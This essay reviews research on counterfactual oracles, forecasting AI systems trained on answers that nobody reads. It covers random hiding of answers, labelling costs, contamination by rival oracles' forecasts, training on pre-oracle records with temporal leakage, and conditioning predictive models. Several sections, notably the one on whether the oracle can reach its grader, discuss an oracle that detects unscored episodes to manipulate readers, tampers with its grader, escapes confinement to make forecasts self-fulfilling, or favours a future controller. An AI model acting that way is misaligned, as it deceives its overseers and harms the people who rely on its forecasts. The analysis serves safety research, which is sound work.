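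The random selection comes from an idea in Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Usually, a model is trained on a set of labelled examples and then put to use. Christiano points out that this can go wrong if the world changes after the examples were collected, or if the model learns a coincidence in them that does not hold elsewhere. He proposes to keep training the model on a random sample of the cases it handles in use, choosing each case only after the model has handled it.

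If the model can't predict the draw, it can't treat the hidden questions differently from the others. The hidden questions and answers are then a fair sample of all the questions and answers. If 5% of the oracle's answers are far from what would happen if nobody read them, about 5% of the hidden answers will be too, and the developer will find out when the labels arrive. Christiano concludes that a model that behaves well on its training cases must also behave well on the others.

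This guarantee concerns frequencies, so it gives little protection against rare disasters. At a 1% hiding rate, readers will see on average 99 answers with a given fault before the draw hides one, and only the hidden one leads to a correction. If a single answer could do irreparable damage, there is a 99% chance that people will read it. The guarantee also covers only the questions and answers, not the outcomes, which still depend on publication.

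The guarantee fails if the model can tell which episodes are hidden. Suppose the developer hides every hundredth answer instead of choosing at random. A model that keeps count could forecast 6 on every hundredth question and 600 on all the others, with zero training error. An ordinary network probably wouldn't learn this, because a single rule for all questions is simpler, but the labels wouldn't correct it if it did. A model with aims of its own could give accurate answers when they count for training and use the rest to influence its readers.

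Drawing the number after the answer removes one kind of clue. If the developer decided beforehand whether anyone would read the answer, the staff might phrase a question more carelessly when they knew that nobody would. Drawing the number later does not help if the generator is predictable. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographic generator, whose output is designed to be unpredictable even to a determined adversary, and he thinks the whole method is more than most cases require. He values it because it shows that an almost perfectly robust solution exists for extreme cases and requires fairly few resources. Since using a cryptographic generator takes almost no extra effort, there seems to be little reason to do without one when the oracle is very capable.

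### What the labels cost

At a 1% hiding rate, 1,000 questions yield about 10 labels on average, but 100 questions yield none 37% of the time. A developer needs about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one label. If the oracle forecasts a single company every quarter, the developer will wait an average of 25 years for a label.

Hiding more answers gives more labels but leaves more users without an answer. At a 10% rate, 1,000 questions yield about 100 labels, and about 100 users get no answer. If the oracle predicts floods, even a 1% rate means that about one correct warning in a hundred never reaches the people at risk. The developer will be most reluctant to hide answers to the most important questions, which are also the ones where errors matter most. One compromise is to hide many answers early on, when they are still poor and users lose little, and fewer later.

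The oracle can answer several questions under a single draw, and Armstrong's formula adds up their scores. This lets the developer ask about joint outcomes, such as whether two companies will fail in the same year. Grouping 100 questions into ten batches of ten leaves the expected number of labels at one but raises the chance of getting none from 37% to 90%.

A question about the next five years produces no label until those years have passed, even if the developer hides the very first answer. If users ask 200 such questions a year, the oracle will have answered 1,000 of them before the first label arrives. Readers will have seen about 990 of those answers before the oracle receives any correction from this kind of question. Each label, when it arrives, will score a prediction that the model made five years earlier.

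One way to shorten the wait is to train on questions that can be answered soon and hope that the lessons carry over to longer-term ones. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) considers the similar problem of predicting the results of computations too large to run. The paper suggests training a model on many small computations until it can predict medium-sized ones, and then using medium-sized ones to teach it about large ones. For example, a model could learn to predict where a ball will end up in a large simulated environment by watching it in small ones. An oracle could likewise move from one-month questions to one-year questions and then to five-year ones. But the ball obeys the same laws in an environment of any size, whereas some economic effects do not show up within a month. If a forecast leads a company to build a factory, the factory's earnings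 in its first month will be of little help in predicting its earnings in its fifth year.

Christiano is more hopeful about the number of labels needed. He thinks a sophisticated model that also learns from unlabelled material would need about as much data in total as one that had no labels. The model would then already have learned most of what it needed about companies and floods, so the hidden episodes would only have to show it which question to answer. This is plausible, but he offers it as an impression and reports no experiment.

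### Outcomes that exist only if someone acts

A forecast of company earnings can be checked even if nobody reads it, but a forecast of how well an untried medical treatment works can't be checked unless somebody tests the treatment. The developer can solve this by promising to run a test whenever the answer stays hidden. *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 offer of $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives an example. Suppose somebody wants to fund the best of a million AI safety projects. They commit to picking two projects at random if the answer stays hidden, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which project it expects to beat the others most consistently.

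Usable labels would also be rare in this example, because with a million projects and two random picks, the team that the oracle names will almost never be one of the two funded. A developer could instead have the oracle forecast how every team would do, and score the forecasts for the two funded teams. Every hidden episode would then produce usable labels, and the model would have to generalise from the funded teams to the rest.

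Such promises can be expensive. If testing a treatment costs $1 million and the hiding rate is 1%, the average cost is $10,000 per question, but ten labels still cost $10 million. The developer also has to keep the promise. If the hospital cancels the trial and the program records every untested treatment as a failure, the oracle will learn to predict that treatments fail.

Armstrong's rules required entrants to fix the length of each episode and say how to calculate the outcome, because the oracle must get its score before the episode ends. For a slow treatment, this may mean judging a trial by tumour size after one year instead of by survival after ten. The oracle will then predict tumour size, and the training procedure cannot settle the medical question of whether that is worth knowing.

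Some actions are too dangerous to commit to taking whenever the answer is hidden. In one of his contest entries, Dai imagined a committee that asks what would happen if it took some action X. If the answer stays hidden, the committee has to do X and record the consequences. This may be fine for a change in office hours, but to learn what would follow the release of a dangerous virus, somebody would have to release it in 1% of cases. Hidden episodes can therefore supply labels for warnings about harms that are coming anyway, but can't safely do so for harms that would happen only if the developer caused them.

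According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for this kind of oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. The oracle predicts what people would have produced, and users read the prediction instead of waiting. In another of his entries, Dai proposes asking the oracle for the best posts that will appear on a research forum over some future period if nobody sees its answer. Labelling this question takes little extra work because people write the posts anyway. If nobody would otherwise do the work, people have to do it by hand in every hidden episode. If 1% of episodes are hidden, the oracle could still save up to 99% of the labour, provided that its predictions are good enough to use.

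### Whether the oracle can reach its own grader

The derivation assumes that a hidden answer cannot affect the outcome or the score. In his post, Dai argued that this assumption was safe if only a simple automatic system saw the answer during training. Such a system just measures the distance between two numbers, so he thought the oracle could neither make its own prediction come true nor cheat to get a good score.

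Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this was a large assumption, because the grading system is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle and the oracle's behaviour can affect it. Turner argued that making the machine hard to tamper with does not remove the problem, because the developer would still be running a system that was looking for ways to do harm. Efforts to confine a dangerous AI system face the same difficulty.

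Dai replied that his precautions surely made the risk much smaller. The answer sits in a memory buffer with hardly any processing, the label comes from elsewhere, and comparing the two is trivial. He asked whether Turner really thought the risk was comparable to that of a system whose label is produced after people have read its answer. Dai seems right that his setup is less risky than such a system. Most of the ways a forecast can change the world depend on people reading it, and hiding the forecast prevents those.

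Christiano added that the training algorithm would not push the model towards tampering. Gradient descent, the usual algorithm, treats the label as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for being able to change the label. A model that broke into the grader and recorded a perfect score would stop receiving corrections, but he pointed out that the same is true of any other interference with training. He considered this part of inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the goal it was scored on in training.

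This led Dai to distinguish between two models that training might produce. One tries to match the real label, and the other tries to make the grader record a small error. Both forecast 6 for the company as long as neither can cheat, so developers can't tell them apart however many hidden episodes they run. Dai first thought that Turner's concern would disappear if developers could ensure that training produced the model that tries to match the real label.

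Dai then saw that even this model could be dangerous. If it escaped its confinement, it could make its forecast accurate by changing the company's earnings. The developer needs a consequence-blind oracle, one that tries to match the label while acting as if it had no influence on it, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce one. He later added a note to the original post saying he had changed his mind about its claim that cheating and self-confirming predictions couldn't happen.

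Turner's objection does not apply to a network of 128 units, which could not plan a break-in. It matters for the very capable oracles that Armstrong designed the procedure for. Hidden episodes provide no evidence about whether such an oracle is good or bad, because both kinds give the same answers until the bad one gets an opportunity to break in.

Dai also lists a problem that the design leaves open, which is that a hostile government or AI system could one day take over the grader and control the oracle's labels. An oracle that foresaw this could start giving answers that served its future controller, because those answers would score well. Questions that take longer to resolve make this worse, because a five-year question gives someone five years to seize the source of its label. For these reasons, Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rorke were wrong or misleading to describe their designs as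 both safe and useful.

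## How other predictions contaminate the labels

A label can be contaminated even when the oracle's answer is sealed and the grader is secure. The company in the toy model reacts to forecasts from any source, so if its customers read another forecast while the oracle's answer stays hidden, the label still comes from a world with a forecast in it.

### The same question, asked again

Hudson and Treutlein expect repeated questions to be a problem in practice, because the people who run an oracle will want answers to everything they ask. If an answer is hidden, they will ask again, perhaps in other words or in several parts. Suppose the oracle hides 1% of its answers and users repeat the question whenever an answer is hidden. The second answer is published 99% of the time, so users go without a forecast in only one of every hundred cases where the first answer was hidden. This cuts the effective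 hiding rate from 1% to 0.01%, but the training program still treats the outcome after every hidden first answer as a clean label.

Armstrong and O'Rorke describe the same mistake with a second oracle. Let E1 be the event that the first oracle's answer stays hidden, and E2 the same event for the second oracle. The developer wants E(F | E1, E2), the average outcome when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle, if trained only on episodes where its own answer is hidden, learns E(F | E1), the average outcome when nobody reads its answer, whether or not anyone reads the second oracle's. If users take the question to a second oracle and it answers 6, then E(F | E1) is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8, or about 7.8, while E(F | E1, E2) is still 6.

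Asking a second oracle the same question does no harm if its answer doesn't affect the outcome, as with rainfall. It also does no harm for a project that fails only if somebody predicts its failure, since both oracles will predict success.

### Two oracles that learn from each other

Other forecasts often appear even when the first oracle is silent. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. If one oracle makes a forecast that is not a fixed point, the other has a reason to give a different one, so the pair is stable only at a fixed point. A reader of Dai's post raised a similar worry about the stock market, suggesting that oracles built by different groups will learn from each other's published answers unless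 the groups share a random number generator.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's toy model has only one oracle, but it is easy to add another. The figures that follow are calculations from the extended model and not experimental results. Suppose two oracles forecast the same company, each hides 1% of its answers independently, and each learns the mean of its own labels. Suppose also that a forecast from either oracle affects the company as much as the single forecast did before. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, there is a 1% chance that the second one's is hidden too, and the company then earns b. Otherwise the company earns 0.7b + 0.6o, where o is the second oracle's forecast. The two oracles are alike, so they settle at the same forecast:

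o = 0.01b + 0.99(0.7b + 0.6o)

o = b(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.6)

For b = 6, this gives about 10.4, close to the fixed point of 10.5. If the two oracles hide their answers on the same draws, every label is 6 and both learn 6.

The first equation is the same as the one for a single oracle that trains on every quarter, published or hidden. A second oracle with its own random draws therefore cancels the whole benefit of training only on hidden episodes. How far the forecasts drift depends on how many hidden episodes are free of other forecasts:

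| Share of hidden episodes with no other forecast | Forecast at which the oracles settle |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 |
| 1% | 10.4 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 90% | 6.2 |
| 99% | 6.02 |
| 100% | 6 |

The table also applies to a single oracle whose users ask again and get the same forecast. If users keep asking until they get an answer, the top row applies.

A developer who could recognise the clean labels could discard the rest, but would have few left. If each oracle's answer has an independent 1% chance of staying hidden, two oracles' answers both stay hidden for about one question in 10,000. With three oracles, all the answers stay hidden for one question in a million.

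The company has only one fixed point, so its oracles can end up in only one place, but the bank run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the chance of a run would be 30% if nobody published a forecast, and two oracles with independent 1% draws forecast whether one will happen. Repeated training takes them to about 10% if both start with a forecast of 50%, and to about 88% if both start at 70%. With shared draws, they learn 30% from either starting point. Contaminated labels thus bring back the problem that the counterfactual was meant to remove, in which something other than the facts about the bank determines whether a run is likely.

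Paul Christiano doubted that this matters much. In the comments on *Contest*, he granted that ordinary training converges to a fixed point but asked why that was bad. Training selects the model that best predicts data already collected from a world full of other models' predictions, rather than the model whose predictions would come true if people used it. On his view, nothing in the process is trying to manipulate anybody. This is a fair answer to the fear of a scheming oracle, but the bank's customers panic at a forecast of 88% whether or not anything intended them to.

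### Answers that give the hidden one away

Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected, so published answers can reveal a hidden one. For example, the baselines of Armstrong and O'Rorke's 26 companies add up to 325. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 325 for the whole group and forecasts for 25 of the companies that add up to 319, anyone can subtract to find the hidden forecast of 6 for the last company. That company's label then comes from a world in which investors know the forecast, even though the file that holds it is still sealed.

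People sometimes have a good reason to consult an oracle while one of its answers is hidden. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, entered Armstrong's contest with a scheme for answering hard questions. When the oracle's answer stays hidden, a person works out the answer with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program compares the result with the hidden answer. The answers to the smaller questions are therefore part of the world that the oracle is supposed to predict. Dai wondered whether the oracle might shape them to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano didn't see a danger, because each answer is scored only on its own question.

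Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers stay hidden too, but he conceded that this would rarely happen. At a 1% hiding rate, a question with two smaller ones would qualify one time in a million. Dai replied that in those cases people would have to do all the work by hand, and that the number of smaller questions can grow exponentially as each one splits into more. As a compromise, Hubinger proposed raising the hiding rate with each smaller question, or weighting the rewards so that most of the expected reward comes from cases in which every answer stays hidden. Raising the hiding rate gives more clean labels but less help to the person.

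An oracle's silence can also give its users a reason to build a replacement. This is unlikely for a question about next week, but five years of silence would give them plenty of time. A new oracle damages the labels more than an existing competitor does, because no agreement among the existing oracles covers it.

### Keeping other forecasts out

The simplest remedy is a rule that nobody repeats a hidden question until its outcome is known. The developer needs a log of all questions, a program that recognises rephrased ones, and the authority to refuse repeats from any user. The log will show any breach within the developer's own system, but not whether a user took the question to another company's oracle. Armstrong's contest rules dealt with this by generally forbidding other oracles on the same problem, and entrants who wanted to use several had to justify the exception.

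Companies can keep their oracles from contaminating each other's labels by sharing the random draw that decides whether answers are hidden. They have to agree on what counts as the same question and when it starts and ends. They also have to store their oracles' answers before the draw, because an oracle that answers later could receive information that its answer will stay hidden. The hardest part is getting every company to join, since a company that publishes while the others are silent has the only forecast on the market and can charge a great deal for it. A public breach is easy to see, but a forecast sold privately to a few investment funds may still move prices without leaving a record that the other developers can inspect.

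The developer can also look for contamination in the outcomes. If the labels are clean, the company earns 6 in hidden quarters and 7.8 in quarters when the oracles publish 6, a gap of 1.8. If two oracles have drifted to 10.4, the company earns about 10.4 on average in both kinds of quarter, and the gap nearly disappears. Their published forecasts also miss by only about 0.04. Very accurate published forecasts are therefore a warning sign for a counterfactual oracle on any subject where people respond to forecasts. They don't prove contamination, because the gap is also zero when nobody responds, as with rainfall. To distinguish contamination from a lack of response, the developer could publish deliberately varied forecasts for some companies and check whether earnings change with them.

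Forecasts on related questions can reveal a withheld forecast, so a broader rule would have every oracle withhold all its forecasts on randomly chosen topics. If semiconductor prices are chosen, no oracle publishes forecasts of those prices, of chipmakers' earnings or of phone prices. Someone has to decide where each topic ends, and widening a topic hides more information but leaves more users without answers. A program can test the boundary by guessing the hidden forecast from everything the oracles still publish, with its guesses also kept sealed. If it guesses better with the oracles' answers than with ordinary public information alone, the topic is too narrow.

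In the comments on *Contest*, a reader proposed temporarily stopping all use of oracles. The reader worried that a hostile AI system could arise while an answer was hidden and write a message for the oracle to predict, which people would then read in the present. If people at that later time were also reading an oracle's predictions, the message could have come from even further in the future. The reader first suggested never using one oracle within the period that another was predicting, which would need worldwide coordination. In a later, less strict version, everyone would stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead had an answer hidden, and "erasure insurance" would compensate the customers.

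A pause of this kind would also keep other forecasts out of the labels, but how much time the oracles spend switched off depends on how the developer draws which answers to hide. Suppose users ask 100 month-long questions a day, and the developer draws separately for each, with a 1% chance of hiding the answer. On 63% of the days when the oracles are running, at least one answer will stay hidden and they will stop for a month, so they will be off almost all the time. With one draw for all of a month's questions, they would be off for about one month in a hundred.

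### What remains when every oracle is silent

Even when all oracles are silent for a quarter, their earlier forecasts still affect that quarter's earnings. Suppose the oracles publish the same forecast o every quarter, which changes that quarter's earnings by 0.6o − 1.8, and a third of the change carries over from each quarter to the next. In a hidden quarter, the leftover effects of earlier forecasts then add up to half the effect of one forecast. An oracle that learns from such quarters converges to a forecast of about 7.3, the solution of o = 6 + 0.5(0.6o − 1.8). The forecast still depends on itself because earlier forecasts affect the labels it learns from.

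Longer silence reduces this error. If the oracles stay silent for four quarters in a row and train only on the fourth, their forecast comes to about 6.03. But a developer would have to give up a year of forecasts for each label. The method also works only for effects that fade. Silence won't remove a factory that the company built because of an old forecast, or make people forget that oracles exist.

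Hudson and Treutlein argue that removing one oracle from a collection changes little, so an oracle that assumes only its own answers are hidden predicts much the same thing as one that makes no such assumption. They therefore think only predicting the no-oracle world removes these fixed points, although nobody knew how to train an oracle to do that. Their conclusion seems too strong if developers can coordinate, because two oracles with shared draws learn 6 in the toy model even though both still exist. It is more plausible when past answers matter, because shared draws don't remove their influence. But withholding answers never produces labels from the no-oracle world, because oracles remain possible even when all of them are silent.

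Later work has mostly addressed a different question instead of finding a way to collect those labels. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the follow-up that Hudson and Treutlein had announced, proposes a test for self-fulfilling predictions. The developer tells a model that people will try to do whatever it says, asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and checks whether the model tends to predict simple experiments. The developer then repeats the test but tells the model that people will ignore its answer. A difference between the two results would suggest that the model takes its influence into account, but the test doesn't show what a world without oracles would be like.

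Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, rejects the hidden-answer counterfactual. Once people read an answer, he argues, the assumption that they never learn it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. He accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice between fixed points. A rule fixed in advance makes his oracle report the smallest set of values that stays correct whichever part of it readers decide to believe. If the answer has to be an interval, then under fairly mild conditions on how people react, it runs from the outcome when people get no information to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the company, the interval is 6 to 10.5.

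The interval may be too wide to be useful. In one of Heitzig's examples, a startup's chance of success is 40% without an answer, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. A version of his rule that includes all the self-fulfilling forecasts gives 10% to 90%. The method also still needs clean labels, because one end of the company's interval is what the company earns when the oracle gives no information. If a competitor publishes 10.5 whenever the oracle gives no information, the company earns 10.5 in those quarters and the interval shrinks to that single number. Only the report the oracle actually makes gets a label, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to the reports it never makes.

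*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset and keeping the consequences of its published predictions out of training. Two such predictors could not pull each other's predictions towards 10.4 by the process above, because neither would collect labels during use. But the predictor is meant to forecast the real world, including the effects of its own published answers. And a dataset assembled after oracles came into wide use would already include the effects of other oracles' forecasts.

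## Training on records from before oracles existed

A developer who wants outcomes that no oracle has influenced can use records from before oracles came into use, when nobody read their forecasts or waited for the next one. These records don't perfectly match the no-oracle world, because oracles were possible then and people were trying to build them, but they come closer to it than a hidden episode does.

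### How to replay the past

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train a model on past events as follows:

1. They choose a cut-off date and freeze a collection of news articles at that date, leaving out any article without a clear publication date.
2. From the frozen articles, they generate a yes-or-no question about something that will be settled after the cut-off.
3. The model reads only material from before the cut-off and gives a probability.
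4. A second model, which never sees the forecast, looks up the outcome in later articles.
5. The training program scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and updates the first model.

The model answers each question four times, and the update compares the four answers. Suppose the event happened and the forecasts were 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%. Their scores are −0.22, −0.51, −0.69 and −1.20, which average −0.66. The first two scores are above the average, so the update makes the reasoning behind those answers more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

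Researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211.

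### Three policies with the same score

A good score on past questions does not show what the model has learned to predict. Suppose the company from the toy model earned 4 in one quarter of 2015. Following Hudson and Treutlein, an oracle could have learned to predict any of three things: the actual future, including how people react to its answer; the future as it would be without its answer; or a future in which some other oracle answers, without recognising that it is that oracle. Nobody published an oracle's forecast in 2015, so an oracle that had learned any of the three would predict 4 and get a perfect score.

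The three policies give different answers once people start reading them. If the company's baseline is now 6, the first policy gives 10.5 and the second gives 6. The third depends on the oracle's prediction of the other oracle's forecast, and gives 7.2 if that prediction is 5. Even a century of old quarters would not distinguish these policies, because no answers were published in any of them. A single quarter today in which the answer is kept hidden would be enough, because the squared errors of the three answers against its label of 6 are 20.25, 0 and 1.44.

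Testing the model on later questions doesn't help either if nobody reads the forecasts. *Future-as-Label* treats outcomes as "independent of the model" and leaves feedback during deployment for future work. This is reasonable for a research prototype, but the assumption would fail for an oracle with many readers. The first policy may even be the most natural one to learn, because every label in the archive is something that really happened.

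Hudson and Treutlein describe a similar ambiguity about when the oracle aims for its forecast to be accurate. One kind of oracle aims only to give its best estimate at the time. Another aims for the forecast to look accurate in hindsight. If the second kind predicted a merger in January and one of the companies asked it for advice in March, it would have a reason to recommend the merger. An oracle trained on historical data can't influence the outcomes it predicts, so both kinds do equally well in training.

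### What trained forecasters have achieved

Several groups have trained language models on resolved questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated automatically. The model saw each question once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its answers to each question gave a score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

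In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that runs its own web searches. It scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). Both scores are slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with market probabilities between 10% and 90%, but the result is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Training more clearly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, reducing calibration error by 31%.

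When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the market price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189. Records from before oracles existed also contain human forecasts such as market prices, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model may copy these forecasts from its training data or search results. If the no-oracle world is supposed to exclude human forecasters too, records that include betting markets don't show that world, even if they predate oracles.

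### Answers that leak into the question

Training a model to predict past events works only if the model doesn't already know what happened. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles and found that over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word. When they trained a model without removing these leaks, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

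A leak can also come from the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues cite a dataset of resolved questions that includes one on whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not be certain until 2036, so a model can deduce that the answer is yes from the fact that the question has already been resolved. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw.

Search is a larger source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One article from 2016 had a sidebar that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model scored 0.24 with only clean pages and 0.11 with the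 leaky ones (lower is better).

Stricter filters help but don't remove every leak. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, still had leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results after filtering. If leaks are spread evenly, a model that reads ten results per question will see at least one leak on about 13% of questions. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably tell when information became available.

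*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves that it is impossible to tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much of a model's accuracy comes from leaked answers rather than from skill or legitimate knowledge of recent events. The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before the end of its training data than on later ones. In the paper's test, four of five leading models showed the pattern that this check treats as leakage, even though every question was resolved after the models' training data ended.

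Zhang and Stadie measured the effect directly by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. That copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one document per question and by about 0.04 with sixteen. By comparison, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' whole training procedure improved their model's score by 0.025, although on different questions.

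Leakage makes it hard to find training records that are free of both oracles' influence and later information. Older records are less influenced by oracles, but information about their outcomes has had more time to spread. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 46% of the pages that Google returned for cut-offs in 2021, compared with 27% for 2025. A current model's training data also covers the events of 2015, so the groups that trained forecasters mostly used recent questions. Afifi and colleagues used only events from after the release of their base model, including one from June 2026, and records that recent can't come from before oracles existed.

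### Models that stop at a date

The developer could instead train a new model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, whose training data stop at that year. The 2013 model can forecast events from 2014 onwards without having read about them. Each model's instruction training also uses documents from its own year, because ordinary examples of how to answer questions could mention later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents similar models and describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events were.

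The *DatedGPT* models are small. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments). They can still extract useful information from news, since trading on their predictions from 61,000 headlines gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20. But a developer who wants a highly capable oracle would have to train a far larger model from scratch on old text, and the earlier the cut-off, the less text there is.

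Old text sometimes contains later facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model trained on text up to that year, mentions another model with a 1930 cut-off that had information about the president in 1936. A third model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

Even a clean model from 2013 needs recent news to predict next quarter, and that news contains the effects of oracles. Suppose the model has learned from old records that a company usually earns about what it earned last quarter. Its published forecasts for the toy company would then climb from 6 towards 10.5, as they did under repeated retraining, even though this model is never retrained.

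### When the clean records end

AI forecasts have been public since at least 2024. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, dates the first AI entries in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting contest, to summer 2024. The best AI systems now rival the top human entrants. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI entry came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 contest. It also reports that on ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters, the median member of the public fell from 2nd place to 22nd in the year to October 2025.

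Contest results measure how accurate forecasts are, not how many people read them or change their plans because of them. They also leave out forecasts that people get privately from a chatbot or that an investment fund keeps to itself. Mid-2024 is therefore only a rough marker for the end of clean records, and the real date probably differs between subjects. Rainfall records are still clean, but share prices may have stopped being clean long before language models, since automated trading was already widespread by the flash crash of 2010.

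The marker also applies to the outcome, not the date of the question. If clean records end in mid-2024, the last clean question about an outcome five years ahead is one somebody could have asked in mid-2019.

### How fast a clean record ages

An old label has no oracle in it, but it describes an older economy. A simple calculation, with invented numbers and not taken from any published study, shows when it is still the better choice. Suppose the company's baseline grows by 5% a year and is now 6. A fresh label from a quarter in which an oracle published 6 is 7.8, or 30% too high. A clean label from t years ago is 6/1.05^t, which is too low. The two errors are equal when the old label has fallen to 70% of today's baseline:

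1.05^t = 1/0.7, so t ≈ 7.3 years.

The old label is then 4.2, which is 1.8 below the true baseline, while the fresh one is 1.8 above it. Any clean label less than about seven years old is closer than the fresh one. The period depends heavily on the growth rate and on how much the forecasts inflate earnings:

| Baseline growth per year | Fresh label 10% too high | Fresh label 30% too high | Fresh label 75% too high |
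|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3 years | 18.0 years | 70.0 years |
| 5% | 2.2 years | 7.3 years | 28.4 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 3.7 years | 14.5 years |

The last column applies once the forecasts have reached the fixed point of 10.5. If clean records ended in mid-2024, the newest are now a little over two years old and, at 5% growth, about 10% too low. They would remain more accurate than labels inflated by 30% until about autumn 2031.

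The developer could make old labels last longer by adjusting them for growth, but should use a growth rate from before oracles. Suppose forecasts came into use gradually over the past five years and raised the company's earnings by 30% in total. Together with ordinary growth, this would have made earnings grow by about 10.7% a year. Scaling up a five-year-old label at that rate gives 7.8, the same inflated figure as a fresh label. With a rate from before oracles, even one that is wrong by one percentage point, the adjusted label stays closer than the fresh one to what earnings would be without oracles for roughly 28 to 37 years, depending on whether the rate is too high or too low. But the developer has to assume that the old trend would have continued without oracles, and can't confirm this from earnings since then.

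## Asking a language model to predict a described world

Hudson and Treutlein also suggested a method that needs no labels from the no-oracle world. A developer trains a model to predict all kinds of text, as language model developers already do, and then gives it text describing a world where oracles are impossible. The model's continuation is the forecast. They thought this might work if the model "generalizes in the desired way". They developed the idea with Evan Hubinger and two others in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

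This method uses the words of existing documents as training labels. Users introduce the counterfactual only when they query the model, so nobody has to hide an answer or wait five years for an outcome.

### One query, step by step

Suppose a developer wants research on a malaria vaccine from a world in which advanced AI was never possible.

1. The developer trains a model on a huge collection of documents. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the word that actually came next.
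2. The developer writes the opening of a document from the other world. It could be a medical journal dated 2050, with an editorial that mentions in passing that every attempt to build a learning machine failed, followed by the title of an article on malaria.
3. The model computes which words are likely to come next. To do this well, it has to represent what kind of world and what kind of author would produce such an opening.
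4. A program draws a word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the article is complete.
5. The developer reads the article. No outcome ever arrives to compare it with, so the query leads to no training update.

For a question with a numerical answer, such as the company's earnings, the developer could repeat step 4 a thousand times and average the results.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the procedure that collects the training documents to a camera. The model learns to predict what the camera will show, so a developer can only condition it on what the camera could show. They call this kind of condition an observation conditional. The impossibility of oracles is a fact about a world that no camera can record, so the developer can only supply documents that would be likely if oracles were impossible. The same documents may also be likely for other reasons.

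Small changes to the opening of a document can greatly change how a model continues it. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. This is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would have contained at the time. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution, though the passage they print contains only generalities. They couldn't tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce.

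### Fiction, tests and AI authors

Nearly every document that describes a world without the possibility of AI is a story or a thought experiment, so training rewards a model for continuing a journal article from such a world as a novel would. Hubinger and colleagues think developers can fix this by adding observations that rarely accompany fiction, such as news coverage of the article, technical reviews from other sources and signed endorsements. They also suggest labelling every training document with its true date and web address, so that developers can ask for a text from a particular journal's site. They don't expect fiction to remain a serious problem.

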